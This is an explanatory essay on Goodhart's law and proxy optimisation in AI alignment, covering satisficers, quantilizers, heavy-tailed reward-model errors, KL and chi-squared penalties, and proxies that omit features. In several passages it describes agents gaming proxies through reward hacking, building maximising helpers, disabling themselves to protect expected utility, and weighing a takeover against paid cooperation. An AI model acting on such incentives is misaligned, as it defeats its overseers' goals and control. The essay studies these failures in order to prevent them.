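A commenter also suggested a target with two bounds, where utility is 1 if the expected number of paperclips is between 8 and 11 and 0 otherwise. This agent has a reason not to become an ordinary maximiser, which would overshoot. It also has no reason to recount, because the target concerns its own expectation, which it knows. But a 50% chance of 20 paperclips meets the target as well as a guaranteed 10 does. Requiring the expectation to stay in range creates a different problem. Armstrong warned that an agent which must never let its expected utility fall below a threshold would blind itself or switch itself off on reaching that threshold, so that bad news could not lower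 its expected utility.

Armstrong's second argument is that "good enough" leaves the agent's behaviour undefined. Suppose the agent can meet its target by pressing a button once. It could press the button and stop, but it would also meet the target by turning itself into a maximiser that presses the button, or by sending out a machine to convert the universe into cream cheese and then pressing the button. A commenter on the first argument worried that a quick way to meet many targets is to build a maximising helper, which may keep running after the satisficer's target is met.

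In practice a satisficer takes the first adequate option it finds, so its behaviour depends on the order in which it considers its options. An agent that tries familiar methods first is probably much safer than one that searches all possible plans at random, even if both have the same target.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer makes that dependence explicit. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary of Taylor's work from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, presents it as a formal version of satisficing. It works in four steps:

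1. Choose a base distribution, which gives each action a probability, for instance how likely a human manager would be to take it.
2. Rank the actions by expected utility, from best to worst.
3. Starting with the best, keep actions until their base probabilities add up to a chosen fraction q.
4. Pick one of the kept actions at random, in proportion to their base probabilities.

If an action's base probability would take the total past q, only the part that fits counts. The definition in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) also covers ties at the boundary, which share the remaining probability in proportion to their base probabilities. Here is an example with q = 0.01, with the plans in order of paperclip output:

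| Plan | Human manager | Quantilizer | Maximiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seize a rival's factory | 0.0001% | 0.01% | 100% |
| Retool the production line | 0.4% | 40% | 0% |
| Add a night shift | 5% | 59.99% | 0% |
| Anything else | 94.5999% | 0% | 0% |

The quantilizer usually takes a sensible action that a manager would take only occasionally. It seizes the factory one time in 10,000, whereas the maximiser always does.

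The safety guarantee follows from the last step. Write γ(a) for the base probability of action a and Q(a) for the probability that the quantilizer picks it. Dropped actions have Q(a) = 0, and kept ones have their probability scaled up by 1/q, so Q(a) ≤ γ(a)/q for every action. Now let c(a) be any cost that is never negative. Then

E_Q[c] = Σ Q(a)·c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ γ(a)·c(a) = (1/q)·E_γ[c].

With q = 0.01, the expected cost is at most 100 times that of the base distribution. If seizing the factory does £1 billion of damage and the other plans do none, the manager's expected damage is £1,000 and the quantilizer's is £100,000, which is exactly the limit. The bound holds even if the designer does not know the cost function, so it covers harms that the proxy leaves out. According to MIRI, Taylor also shows that quantilizing is optimal among strategies that keep costs low in this sense.

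The bound is stricter than a limit on KL divergence. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer's KL divergence from its base distribution is ln 100, or 4.6 nats, and it picks an action with a base probability of one in ten million with probability at most one in 100,000. A policy that picks that action a quarter of the time, and otherwise follows the base distribution, has a lower KL divergence of about 3.5 nats.

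Quantilizing also addresses the worry about maximising helpers. If people would hardly ever build one, a quantilizer based on human behaviour will build one at most 1/q times as often as people would. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* includes quantilizers among the decision rules it examines for a tendency to seek power. The two results are compatible because, when q is 0.01, the bound allows power-seeking to be up to a hundred times as frequent as in human behaviour.

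A quantilizer's safety and usefulness depend on its base distribution. Human behaviour is a fairly safe choice, but a quantilizer that draws on it may rarely find a plan that no human would think of. If the base distribution covers all possible sequences of computer commands, nobody knows its expected cost, so a limit of 100 times that cost guarantees little. MIRI adds that quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

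Repeated use weakens the guarantee too. A human manager who has a one-in-a-million chance of seizing the factory with each decision has about a 1% chance of doing so over 10,000 decisions. The quantilizer in the table has about a 63% chance over the same number of decisions. Few people would accept that risk if the damage were irreversible, even though each decision stays within the bound.

Quantilizing works less well for plans with several steps. If a harmful plan requires ten unusual actions in a row and the agent quantilizes each one separately, the plan can become up to 100¹⁰ times as likely as under the base distribution. Quantilizing the whole plan at once brings the limit back to 100, but the probability of each step then rises by a factor of only about 1.6 on average, so the agent loses much of the improvement the designer wanted.

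### Uncertainty about the goal

Armstrong also proposed that an agent could keep maximising expected utility by treating the goal itself as uncertain and maximising the average over everything the goal might be. In the example in *Using expected utility for Good(hart)*, people care about five known things and about 100 of another 1,000, but the agent does not know which 100. It has a budget of 1,000 to spend on them. Returns diminish roughly as the square root of spending, so spending 200 on one thing raises it to about 14.

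If the agent maximises the average of the five known things, it spends 200 on each and nothing on the rest. Armstrong then replaces this objective with the average of all 105 things that people care about. Each uncertain thing has a one-in-ten chance of being among them. With square-root returns, the best plan spends about 67 on each known thing and 0.67 on each uncertain one, so two-thirds of the budget goes to the uncertain things. If returns were proportional to spending, the uncertain things would get nothing.

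Armstrong then considered that some of the 1,000 things might be expensive to improve. In the example, these need 40 times as much spending to reach the same level, so the agent almost ignores them, even though one may be essential. Armstrong's last version therefore maximises the expected value of the lowest of the 105 things. Once about 40 of the 1,000 are expensive, at least one of them almost certainly matters, so the agent raises everything together. But by the square-root rule, everything then ends up at only about 0.6, including the five known things, which had reached 14.

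In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, Abram Demski disputed that averaging several candidate goals makes optimisation safe. Demski argued that the average of slightly wrong goals is also slightly wrong, so if optimising one such goal is dangerous, optimising the average is too. The average may withstand more optimisation pressure than a single guess, but there is no reason to think it will withstand unlimited pressure. The usual guarantees for Bayesian reasoning also assume that one of the candidates is exactly right.

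The agent may entirely sacrifice even a correct candidate goal to satisfy the others if the correct goal's weight is below one half. In the comments, Demski imagined an agent that gives equal weight to a paperclip goal and a staple goal. An object that serves as both may use more material than either, so the agent does better by making only one kind.

Armstrong replied that the one-half threshold applies only if utility is roughly linear in resources. Suppose the agent weights paperclips at 51% and staples at 49%, and has 100 tonnes of steel. With linear returns it puts all the steel into paperclips, but with square-root returns it puts 52 tonnes into paperclips and 48 into staples. Demski agreed that some further assumption was necessary, but was not sure that it should be about resources.

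Diminishing returns protect only the goals that the agent already considers possible. If people cared about something missing from Armstrong's list, the agent would spend nothing on it in any of the three versions. Armstrong acknowledged that it was unclear where the list would come from, and that the agent might not know whether people want more or less of something. Demski considered quantilizers a better model in one respect, because they let a designer safely apply more optimisation as the goal becomes more certain, but never an unlimited amount.

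Diminishing returns can also discourage gambles for enormous gains. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), from a research organisation, recommends training AI systems to value wealth w according to

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw),

which flattens towards a ceiling of 1. With α = 0.01 per dollar, $394 already has a utility of 0.98. Suppose an AI system has a 50% chance of taking over the world, and a 51% chance of receiving $394 if it cooperates. Taking over is worth at most 0.5, however much wealth it brings, and cooperating is worth slightly more, so the system cooperates.

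An agent close to its ceiling cares almost entirely about probability, as Bostrom's agent does with its million paperclips. No sum would therefore be enough if the chance of a successful takeover were higher than the chance of payment. Forethought accepts that its proposal would not restrain a system that was nearly certain of winning.

### Set points in language models

None of these arguments shows that a trained language model will recount paperclips for ever or rewrite itself as a maximiser. Reading "make a million paperclips" in a prompt does not give a model a two-valued utility function, and Forethought notes that maximising expected utility exactly generally takes too much computation. The guarantees for idealised agents also do not automatically apply to trained models. In a 2026 exchange with a reader, Forethought called the question of how to train a quantilizer an open problem.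 Best-of-n sampling offers a similar guarantee without further training. It selects any given response with at most n times the response's original probability, so the expected cost is at most n times that of the original model.

A few experiments have given language models goals with a set point, a level where both too much and too little are worse. The body keeps its temperature near a set point, for example, and biologists call this kind of regulation homeostasis. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested two small models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, in ten trials of 100 steps for each task. In the homeostasis tasks, the model reads how far an imaginary body is from its target and replies with an amount to consume. Random disturbances also move the level up or down. The model then sees its reward, which is highest in a range around the target and falls on either side.

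With one level to control, both models largely succeeded. With two independent levels, they often started well and then drove one level far above its target. In one trial, GPT-4o mini consumed 15 units of the second resource at step 31, then 20, then 25, and with a few interruptions raised the amount to 325 units per step by step 99. The second level finished 10,978 above its target. In two other trials that Pihlakas and Kuriakose describe, it finished 227 and 131 above. The models could not consume a negative amount, so the only way to correct an overshoot was to consume nothing until the level fell, but in these trials they mostly kept consuming.

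In another task, the models could collect up to ten units per step, split between two resources. Each additional unit of a resource earned less than the one before, so the best strategy was to keep the totals roughly equal. In one trial, Claude 3.5 Haiku put all ten units into the first resource from step 11 onwards and finished with 1,076 units of one and 154 of the other. The models performed notably better when told in the prompt that balance was beneficial, but GPT-4o mini still finished one such trial with 125 units of one resource and 1,105 of the other.

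Unlike Bostrom's agent, which goes to extreme lengths for a tiny increase in its expected score, these models lowered their scores by consuming too much or neglecting a resource. Pihlakas and Kuriakose consider unlimited maximisation the default in reinforcement learning, and suggest that the models may fall back on it or may increasingly copy their own recent actions. A run of 15, 20 and 25 fits either explanation.

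Pihlakas and Kuriakose publish examples of failures but no total scores, so the examples do not show how common the failures were. *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, a post by Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta about the same experiments, reports that the models only sometimes neglected one of the two levels, by no longer correcting for random changes. The post leaves open whether the cause is a lack of ability or a tendency to maximise.

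Newer models appear better at keeping to a goal, but they can still copy another model's drift away from it. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), recent language models managed a hedge fund in a stock-trading simulation, with instructions to maximise profits. They mostly kept to the goal under pressure to abandon it. But when their context contained the actions of a weaker model that had drifted from the goal, they often drifted too and failed to return to it. Drifting here meant maximising less, so copying is a more plausible explanation than a general tendency to maximise.

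## What happens when options are selected by a noisy score

Choosing the options with the highest scores also favours options whose scores were raised by error, which is the regressional variant of Goodhart's law. How much this matters depends on how often large errors occur and which options have them.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, write the measure M as the goal G plus an error ξ (the Greek letter xi):

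M = G + ξ.

A research funder might choose proposals by a reviewer's score. Let G be how much a proposal would achieve, and ξ the reviewer's error. The funder applies optimisation pressure by raising the cut-off. We assume for now that G and ξ are independent, so the reviewer's error doesn't depend on how much the proposal would achieve.

### Normal errors

Suppose that G and ξ both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), and set the zero points so that both average zero. Let b be the goal's share of the variance in the score:

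b = var(G) / (var(G) + var(ξ)).

The quantity G − b·M then has zero covariance with M, because

cov(G − b·M, M) = var(G) − b·(var(G) + var(ξ)) = 0.

For jointly normal quantities, zero covariance implies independence. Learning that M equals m therefore reveals nothing about G − b·M, which still averages zero, and it follows that

E[G | M = m] = b·m = m·var(G) / (var(G) + var(ξ)).

Here is what a score of 4 means when the goal has a variance of 1:

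| Error variance | Expected goal | Expected error | Options scoring above 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 in 430 |
| 9 | 0.4 | 3.6 | 1 in 10 |

In both cases the expected goal is lower than the score, which statisticians call regression to the mean. But a score of 8 doubles the expected goal, to 4 or 0.8. Noise therefore reduces the benefit of selecting harder, but a funder who does so still gets better proposals.

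The correlation between score and goal does weaken among the selected options. With an error variance of 1, it is 0.71 across all options but about 0.27 among those that score above 4. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that it falls to zero as selection tightens, though extremely slowly. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, call this the benign form because the goal's value keeps rising even as the score becomes less informative.

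### Errors with heavier tails

Very large errors are extremely rare under a normal distribution but much more common under a heavy-tailed one, because the heavy-tailed probability of an error above x shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of x.

Suppose that half of the funder's proposals are good and achieve 10, and half are poor and achieve nothing. Choosing at random yields 5 on average. Compare three kinds of error:

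- Normal, with a standard deviation of 10.
- Exponential, with P(ξ > x) = e^(−x/10), which is the borderline case.
- Power law, with P(ξ > x) = (10/x)³ for x above 10, which is heavy-tailed.

The exponential error also has a standard deviation of 10, and the power-law error has one of 8.7. The numbers below are the average achievement of the proposals that score above each cut-off.

| Cut-off | Normal error | Exponential error | Power-law error |
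|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 20 | 8.7 | 7.3 | 8.9 |
| 50 | 9.9 | 7.3 | 6.6 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 7.3 | 5.8 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 7.3 | 5.1 |

To score above 100, a good proposal needs an error above 90 and a poor one needs an error above 100. With normal errors, a good proposal is about 15,000 times as likely to pass as a poor one, so nearly all the proposals that pass are good. With exponential errors, it is 2.7 times as likely to pass, wherever the cut-off is. With power-law errors, it is only 1.37 times as likely at a cut-off of 100 and 1.03 times at 1,000, so an enormous score is almost no evidence of quality.

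Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that, for a wide class of independent heavy-tailed errors, the expected goal returns to its starting level as the cut-off rises if the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than the goal's. They call this catastrophic because selection ends up achieving nothing, which is milder than the word suggests. While the error is independent, the expected goal cannot fall below its starting level, because a better option is always at least as likely to pass the cut-off as a worse one.

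El-Mhamdi and Hoang distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which further selection is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They use a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1. An exponential error produces the weak form, as in the middle column of the table. A power-law error produces the strong form, in which the goal rises as selection strengthens, then falls sharply back to where it began.

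In the strong form, the score and the goal become negatively correlated among the options that pass, because power-law errors tend to overshoot the amount needed to pass. In the funder's case, errors above x average 1.5x. At a cut-off of 100, the poor proposals that pass score 150 on average. The good ones need an error of only 90, so those that pass average 10 + 1.5 × 90 = 145. Among the proposals that pass, a higher score is therefore a sign of lower quality.

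A heavy tail on the goal has the opposite effect. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that if a few options are enormously valuable and the error has a lighter tail than the goal, the correlation between score and goal approaches 1 among the top-scoring options, so the score works best when selection is strongest.

They also give a rule of thumb for how selective one can safely be. With a correlation of 0.99 between score and goal, one should keep at least the top 14% of options, and keeping only the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. These figures assume a heavy-tailed error and a bounded goal. In another of their examples, where the goal has a power-law tail too, the harm begins only at about the top one in four million, compared with about one in 256 under the rule.

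How soon the harm appears also depends on how heavy the tail is. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) simulated best-of-n selection with up to 512 candidates and a bounded goal. They drew errors from Student's t distribution, whose tails become lighter as its parameter ν increases. The goal rose and then fell when ν was between 2.5 and 6, but it was still rising at 512 candidates when ν was 30. In theory, it must eventually return to its starting level in that case too.

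Selecting the best of n candidates mostly draws on the top 1/n of scores, so a fault that affects only the top millionth stays hidden until n approaches a million. Gui and colleagues conclude that no finite set of candidates can show that larger searches are safe.

### Errors that depend on the goal

Real errors are rarely independent of quality. A reviewer may find a weak but fashionable proposal harder to judge than an excellent one.

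Some kinds of dependence make little difference. If G and ξ are jointly normal but correlated, the earlier derivation still works and gives

E[G | M = m] = m·cov(G, M) / var(M).

The goal rises with the score whenever the two are positively correlated to begin with, and people usually choose a score because of that correlation. Majka and El-Mhamdi prove that the result is benign if the goal varies more than the error.

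But normal errors can do harm if they are larger for worse options. Suppose that the funder's reviewers make errors with a standard deviation of 5 for good proposals and 10 for poor ones. The average achievement is 5 with no cut-off, 7.6 with a cut-off of 10, 5.0 with a cut-off of 20 and 0.2 with a cut-off of 30. Selection with a cut-off of 30 therefore does much worse than choosing at random, even though no error has a heavy tail. About one proposal in 1,450 scores above 30, and almost all that do are poor proposals that a reviewer badly overrated.

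Gui and colleagues prove the general result that if errors are normal and their variance is greatest at one level of the goal, best-of-n converges on that level, even if it is below average. They also simulated errors that were larger for worse options, and best-of-n reduced the goal value in four of six cases. In one of those four, the score's rank accuracy, a measure of how well it orders options overall, was still 83%.

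An example from Kwa and colleagues shows that the favourable results are fragile, because making the score more accurate for the best options can make selection by that score less useful. The goal G is normal with a variance of 1, and the error is normal with a variance of 4. If the error applies to every option, the expected goal rises without limit as selection tightens. If the score is instead perfectly accurate for every option with G above 1 or below −1, a score of 10 requires either a true value of 10, which is almost impossible, or a mediocre option with a large error. Kwa and colleagues put the limit of the expected goal at 0. The limit is 1, because mediocre options with G near 1 need the smallest error to reach a high score, but either way the expected goal no longer rises without limit.

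With heavy-tailed errors, dependence between the error and the goal can do more damage. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's example, the goal is positive with an average of 1, and large errors occur almost only when the goal is close to zero. If the probability of an error above x is 1/xᵏ, the expected goal among options that score above a high cut-off m is about 1/mᵏ. At a cut-off of 100, this is 0.0001 for k = 2 and 0.00000001 for k = 4. The expected goal is lower with the lighter tail, k = 4, because a large error is then stronger evidence that the goal is near zero. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the expected goal falls without limit, even though the error has mean zero and the same variance at every level of the goal.

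Errors like these could arise when a system changes the people it serves. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a recommender system whose designers underestimated how strongly past content shapes a user's tastes. Across 100,000 candidate algorithms, the designers' score had a correlation of 0.8 with the true objective. The algorithm with the highest score achieved 986 on the true objective, while the best candidate achieved 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang do not present this very simple simulation as strong evidence about real systems.

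### Why a KL penalty can fail

When developers train a chatbot on a reward model, they usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting policy:

maximise E[M] − λ·KL(π ‖ π₀),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as the most popular way to prevent overoptimisation, used in most implementations as of 2026. The hope is that the reward model stays accurate near the responses it learned from.

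Kwa and colleagues prove that the penalty offers no such protection if the reward is heavy-tailed. There are then policies with an average reward as high as one likes and a KL divergence as close to zero as one likes. The construction has three steps:

1. Choose a very high reward t and a target increase c.
2. Raise the total probability of responses with rewards above t to c/t, and scale down all the others slightly.
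3. The average reward rises by about (c/t) × t = c or more, while the KL divergence is roughly (c/t)·ln((c/t)/p), where p is the original probability of a reward above t.

With the funder's power-law error, c = 1,000 and t = 1 billion, the probability of an error of at least t rises from 10⁻²⁴ to one in a million. This raises the average score by at least 1,000, with a KL divergence of about 0.00004 nats. If the error is normal with a standard deviation of 10, raising its average by 1,000 requires a KL divergence of at least 1,000²/(2 × 10²) = 5,000 nats.

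The difference comes from the logarithm in the KL divergence. Under a power law, ln(1/p) grows so slowly with t that its product with c/t still falls. Under a normal distribution, ln(1/p) grows with the square of t, so the divergence increases as the targeted responses become rarer.

This barely improves the goal, because the policy behaves as before 999,999 times in a million. But the theorem only proves that such policies exist. Kwa and colleagues say the outcome depends on how training proceeds, and that the KL divergence may well grow instead, in which case the goal may improve. Training would also have to find the required responses, and one with a probability of 10⁻²⁴ would almost never turn up by chance. Kwa and colleagues also prove that weakening the penalty raises the goal without limit if the error is independent and light-tailed and the goal has no upper limit.

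### The tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, one built on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) with each model, and 16,000 responses from a Llama chatbot with Starling. The score distributions looked approximately normal, except for Starling's on random tokens, which was ambiguous.

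Because sampling rarely reaches the extremes, they also used a search algorithm to look for text with unusually high rewards. A policy that produced the best text from this search 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the chatbot, but would gain only a few hundredths of a point in average reward. The theorem, by contrast, describes policies that gain enormous reward with little KL divergence.

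These tests covered two fairly small models from 2024 or earlier, and the search reached only a tiny part of the possible text. A light-tailed reward suggests, but does not prove, that its error is light-tailed. Still, the results make heavy tails an unlikely explanation for the overoptimisation that Gao and colleagues had measured in reward models. Kwa and colleagues think the more likely cause is that the error depends on the quality of the response, so the responses that the reward model overrates also tend to be bad.

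Gui and colleagues compared scores with verified correctness on public data, using 32 responses to each prompt. Failures at the top of the score range were rare, and all occurred in code generation. But by their own theorem, 32 responses provide little information about what happens above roughly the 97th percentile of scores.

### A bound that survives heavy tails

Chi-squared divergence (χ²) uses the same ratio w of new to old probability as KL divergence, but averages w − 1 instead of ln w. In the example with the billion-point errors, w is 10¹⁸ for one response in a million, so the chi-squared divergence is about 10¹², while the KL divergence is 0.00004. A penalty on chi-squared divergence would make that policy unattractive.

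Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, turn this into a guarantee about the goal. Measure the proxy and the goal in standard deviations from their averages under the starting policy, and let r be their correlation there, with r greater than zero. The proof is short:

1. Write the proxy as M = r·G + √(1 − r²)·N, where N averages zero, has a variance of 1 and is uncorrelated with G under the starting policy.
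2. Under the new policy, the average of N equals the average of (w − 1)·N under the old one. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most √χ².
3. Averaging the first equation under the new policy and rearranging gives

gain in G ≥ (1/r) × (gain in M − √((1 − r²)·χ²)).

The bound requires only finite variances, not independence or light tails. A policy that maximises the right-hand side cannot do worse than the starting policy, for which the right-hand side is zero. But it may not do any better, and Laidlaw and colleagues show that a guarantee of improvement is difficult to obtain in general.

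The bound is also conservative. Best-of-n has a chi-squared divergence of (n − 1)²/(2n − 1) when ties are negligible. With normally distributed scores, the bound guarantees an improvement from the best of 4 if r is above about 0.42, and from the best of 64 if r is above about 0.91. If the goal and the score are jointly normal, any positive correlation is enough for selection to improve the goal.

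For tasks with many steps, Laidlaw and colleagues compare both how often two policies reach each situation and what they do there. In their simulation of diabetes treatment, the proxy gives too much weight to the cost of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at every step takes nearly the same action as the starting policy each time, but moves the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. The true rewards below use the best penalty strength for each method.

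| Training | Chatbot | Glucose control (thousands) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 16.37 | −72.6 |
| Proxy with no penalty | 9.16 | −599.0 |
| KL penalty on actions | 16.81 | −73.4 |
| Chi-squared penalty on actions | 16.94 | −74.8 |
| KL penalty on situations and actions | same as on actions | −48.9 |
| Chi-squared penalty on situations and actions | same as on actions | −47.6 |

Almost any penalty was far better than none. In glucose control, most of the further improvement came from comparing situations, and the choice between KL and chi-squared mattered little. For the chatbot, the advantage of chi-squared over KL was smaller than the variation between KL training runs. These experiments therefore only modestly support replacing KL, and the main argument for chi-squared is the guarantee.

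Other work supports that argument. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) shows that chi-squared divergence, unlike KL divergence, measures how well a reward model's accuracy carries over from the starting policy to a new one. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that a cap on Rényi divergence, a family that includes ln(1 + χ²), limits how far the average reward can rise, even for some heavy-tailed rewards where a cap on KL divergence does not. But the result does not cover power laws, and limiting the proxy's rise does not by itself ensure that the goal improves.

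### Capping the score

An error that stays within a fixed range has no heavy tail. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, raising a response's probability by one millionth can raise the average reward by at most one millionth, so a policy can no longer make large gains in average reward with very little KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues therefore list bounded rewards as a way to prevent this failure.

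The cap has to apply to each response. Kwa and colleagues show that capping the average reward instead makes the problem worse. A policy can reach the cap through a few extreme responses and then lower its KL divergence from the starting policy almost to zero, so every near-optimal policy achieves about as much of the goal as the starting policy does. Armstrong's satisficer had a similar weakness because it also capped an average.

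Best-of-n is different because it uses only the ranking of the candidates. Smoothly squashing all scores to between 0 and 1 keeps their order, so best-of-n picks the same candidate and heavy-tailed errors do just as much harm. A hard cap changes the choice because it creates ties. If errors follow a power law and the funder picks at random among all proposals scoring above 20, average achievement stays at 8.9 however many proposals arrive. With a cap at 1,000, it can still fall to 5.1.

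Caps can also make results worse. With normal errors, the cap at 20 holds the average at 8.7, when harder selection without it would bring the average close to 10. Kwa and colleagues give the example of an agent that trades shares. Its profits are heavy-tailed, and clipping them would remove its incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

The range of the score matters here, not its granularity. Rounding every score to the nearest hundred leaves far fewer levels but the same heavy tail. Capping the score does not prevent the other failures. When reviewers judged poor proposals less consistently than good ones, the average could still have fallen to 0.2 with scores capped at 30. Exam marks are already capped at 100, and the head teacher who maximised them still chose drilling.

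### Whether these results justify a limit

In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier and colleagues use the tail results to argue for a "principled limit" on how hard developers optimise general-purpose AI. The argument runs as follows:

1. Some error between the developer's goal and the trained system's objective is inevitable.
2. Whether strong optimisation helps or harms depends on the tail of that error relative to the tail of the goal.
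3. Nobody can write down the goal, so nobody can know the tail of the error.
4. Human preferences are complex and the error can grow in many directions, so the strong form is a "plausible default".
5. Nobody can locate the point where harm begins in advance, so developers need a limit.

The fourth step is the weakest. Maier and colleagues acknowledge that the theorems cover only specific families of distributions. Not knowing how heavy a tail is gives no reason to think it is heavy, and the reward models tested so far look light-tailed. Maier and colleagues also say that the strong form is avoided only if the error has a thinner tail than the goal. This condition is too strict, because with an error variance of 9 and a goal variance of 1, the error had the thicker tail and the goal still rose with the score.

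Light tails, however, are not enough for safety. Selection can still leave the goal below its starting level if errors are normally distributed but larger for bad options. The dependence of errors on option quality is therefore a better argument for caution than heavy tails are. Neither argument supports the paper's further conclusion that unlimited optimisation is liable to end in an irreversible loss of control. Maier and colleagues base that conclusion on a separate premise, that capable systems tend to acquire resources and resist correction whatever their goals.

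The fifth step is largely right about prediction, because faults at the very top of the range stay hidden until a search reaches them, but developers can sometimes detect the turning point during the search. Gui and colleagues prove that if the goal has a single peak as the score rises, best-of-n also has a single peak as n rises, so developers can safely stop at the first increase in n that brings no benefit. On real data, they chose a maximum n using half of each task's prompts and tested it on the other half. Their measure of the top scores reliably predicted where a limit would help. The method requires someone to check true outcomes, which is feasible for code and mathematics but not for goals that take years to assess.

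*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* supports the idea of a limit with a different argument, which it calls Goldilocks' Law. However little information a proxy is allowed to carry about the goal, some proxy lets a sufficiently constrained agent improve on present performance. But a sufficiently capable agent that maximises a proxy with so little information causes a catastrophe. This shows that a useful middle range can exist, but it does not locate that range.

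The kind of limit also matters. Maier and colleagues suggest stopping training early or restricting model size, but neither guarantees that rare, overrated responses stay rare. Under heavy tails, a low KL divergence doesn't guarantee this either. Quantilizers, best-of-n with a modest n and chi-squared penalties all restrict how much more likely such responses can become.

When nobody can check the outcome, a funder choosing a cut-off has to weigh two possible mistakes. Stopping at 20 gives up 1.3 points if the errors are normal, but avoids a loss of up to 3.9 points if they follow the power law.

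## Proxies that leave something out or give too little detail

Some errors in a proxy are systematic rather than random. A language test may have no speaking section, and a factory's target may include paperclip output but not injuries. Taking more measurements of the same kind doesn't remove such errors. The harm they do depends first on how large they can get.

### Errors with a limit

Suppose the proxy M is within ε of the goal G for every option. Let a be the option with the highest goal value and b the option with the highest proxy score. Then

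G(b) ≥ M(b) − ε ≥ M(a) − ε ≥ G(a) − 2ε.

The first and last steps use the limit on the error, and the middle step holds because b has the highest proxy score. The option chosen by the proxy is therefore at most 2ε worse in true value than the best option, however hard the optimiser searches. The same 2ε limit applies to policies, because if every outcome's proxy score is within ε of its true value, each policy's average proxy score is within ε of its average true value.

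Rounding is an error of this kind. Rounding the true goal to the nearest multiple of w changes each value by at most w/2, so choosing the option with the highest rounded value loses at most w. If a school could measure learning exactly on a scale from 0 to 100 and rounded it to the nearest ten, choosing the method with the best rounded score would lose at most 10 points. A pass mark of 50 has the same effect as scoring every fail as 25 and every pass as 75, so the loss could reach 50 points, which is a lot, but this limit does not grow with optimisation pressure.

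The limit applies to the quantity the designer rounds. If the designer rounds the reward at every step, the errors can add up. Suppose a robot can either do work worth 0.4 units per step or stand idle. Rounding to whole units gives both options a reward of zero, so the robot may stand idle for 1,000 steps and leave undone work worth 400 units.

A more serious restriction is that the score has to be a rounded version of the goal itself. Laidlaw and colleagues find that in many realistic cases of reward hacking, where a system scores well on the proxy at the expense of the goal, the proxy and the goal differ by arbitrarily large amounts in some situations, so no useful ε bounds the difference.

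### Leaving out a feature

A proxy can be far from the goal because it leaves out something people value. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the world as a list of features, where more of each is better. Limited resources restrict which combinations are possible, and each feature has a lowest possible value. A human can include only some of the features in the proxy. A robot then changes the world gradually, within these limits, until the proxy is as high as possible.

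If this process converges, every feature missing from the proxy ends at its lowest possible value. If one were still above that value, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise a feature in the proxy, and get a higher score.

The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, gives an example with two features, happiness x and beauty y. Neither can fall below zero, and resources require that

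2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20.

True utility is x + y, but the proxy is x alone. If the world starts with 3 units of each, it uses 16 of the 20 units of resources. The robot might first use up the spare resources and then start to sacrifice beauty:

| Happiness (the proxy) | Beauty | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 3.00 | 3 | 6.00 |
| 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| 4.00 | 2 | 6.00 |
| 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

When beauty begins to fall, it falls at a rate of 1.5 units per unit of happiness gained, and this rate rises steadily to four by the third row. The best possible state has 3.32 units of each and a utility of 6.64.

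If beauty could fall to −100, the robot would lower it that far to gain another 0.07 units of happiness, and utility would end at about −96. The continuous scale contributes to the damage. The proof requires a proxy that rises with every increase in the features it includes, so even a tiny gain is enough to justify a huge sacrifice. If the proxy instead rounded happiness down to a whole number, a robot that followed the same path and stopped on reaching the top score would stop at 4 units of happiness and 2 of beauty, no worse than where it began. But the remaining states would tie with that one, so a robot that broke ties at random could still end with very little beauty.

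Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content. Its designers value advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the squares of the four can add up to at most 100. The total of the four is highest, at 20, when each is 5. Optimising a proxy that adds up only two of them raises those two to 7.07 each. If the other two fall to zero, the total is 14.1. Whichever two the proxy included, the total eventually fell below its starting level.

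### When the loss is certain

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give a condition, compactness, under which the loss can become arbitrarily large. It requires that, for every level of utility, the feasible states that reach it form a bounded region. This holds, for example, if utility and resource use are both sums over features and each feature adds less and less utility per unit of resource as it increases. Under this condition, optimising any proxy that omits a feature eventually takes utility below any given level, provided that the omitted feature can fall far enough.

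Neth objects that the proviso may not hold. If the world starts with 2 units each of happiness and beauty, the robot raises utility from 4 to 4.25. Compactness holds, but the human avoids a loss because beauty cannot fall below zero.

Neth also objects that compactness rules out any goal with a worst possible level. Passing x + y through an S-shaped function squeezes utility between 0 and 1 without changing which states are better. Compactness no longer holds, but the robot takes the same path and makes the same mistake, so compactness cannot be the full explanation for the failure.

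Neth proposes two other conditions:

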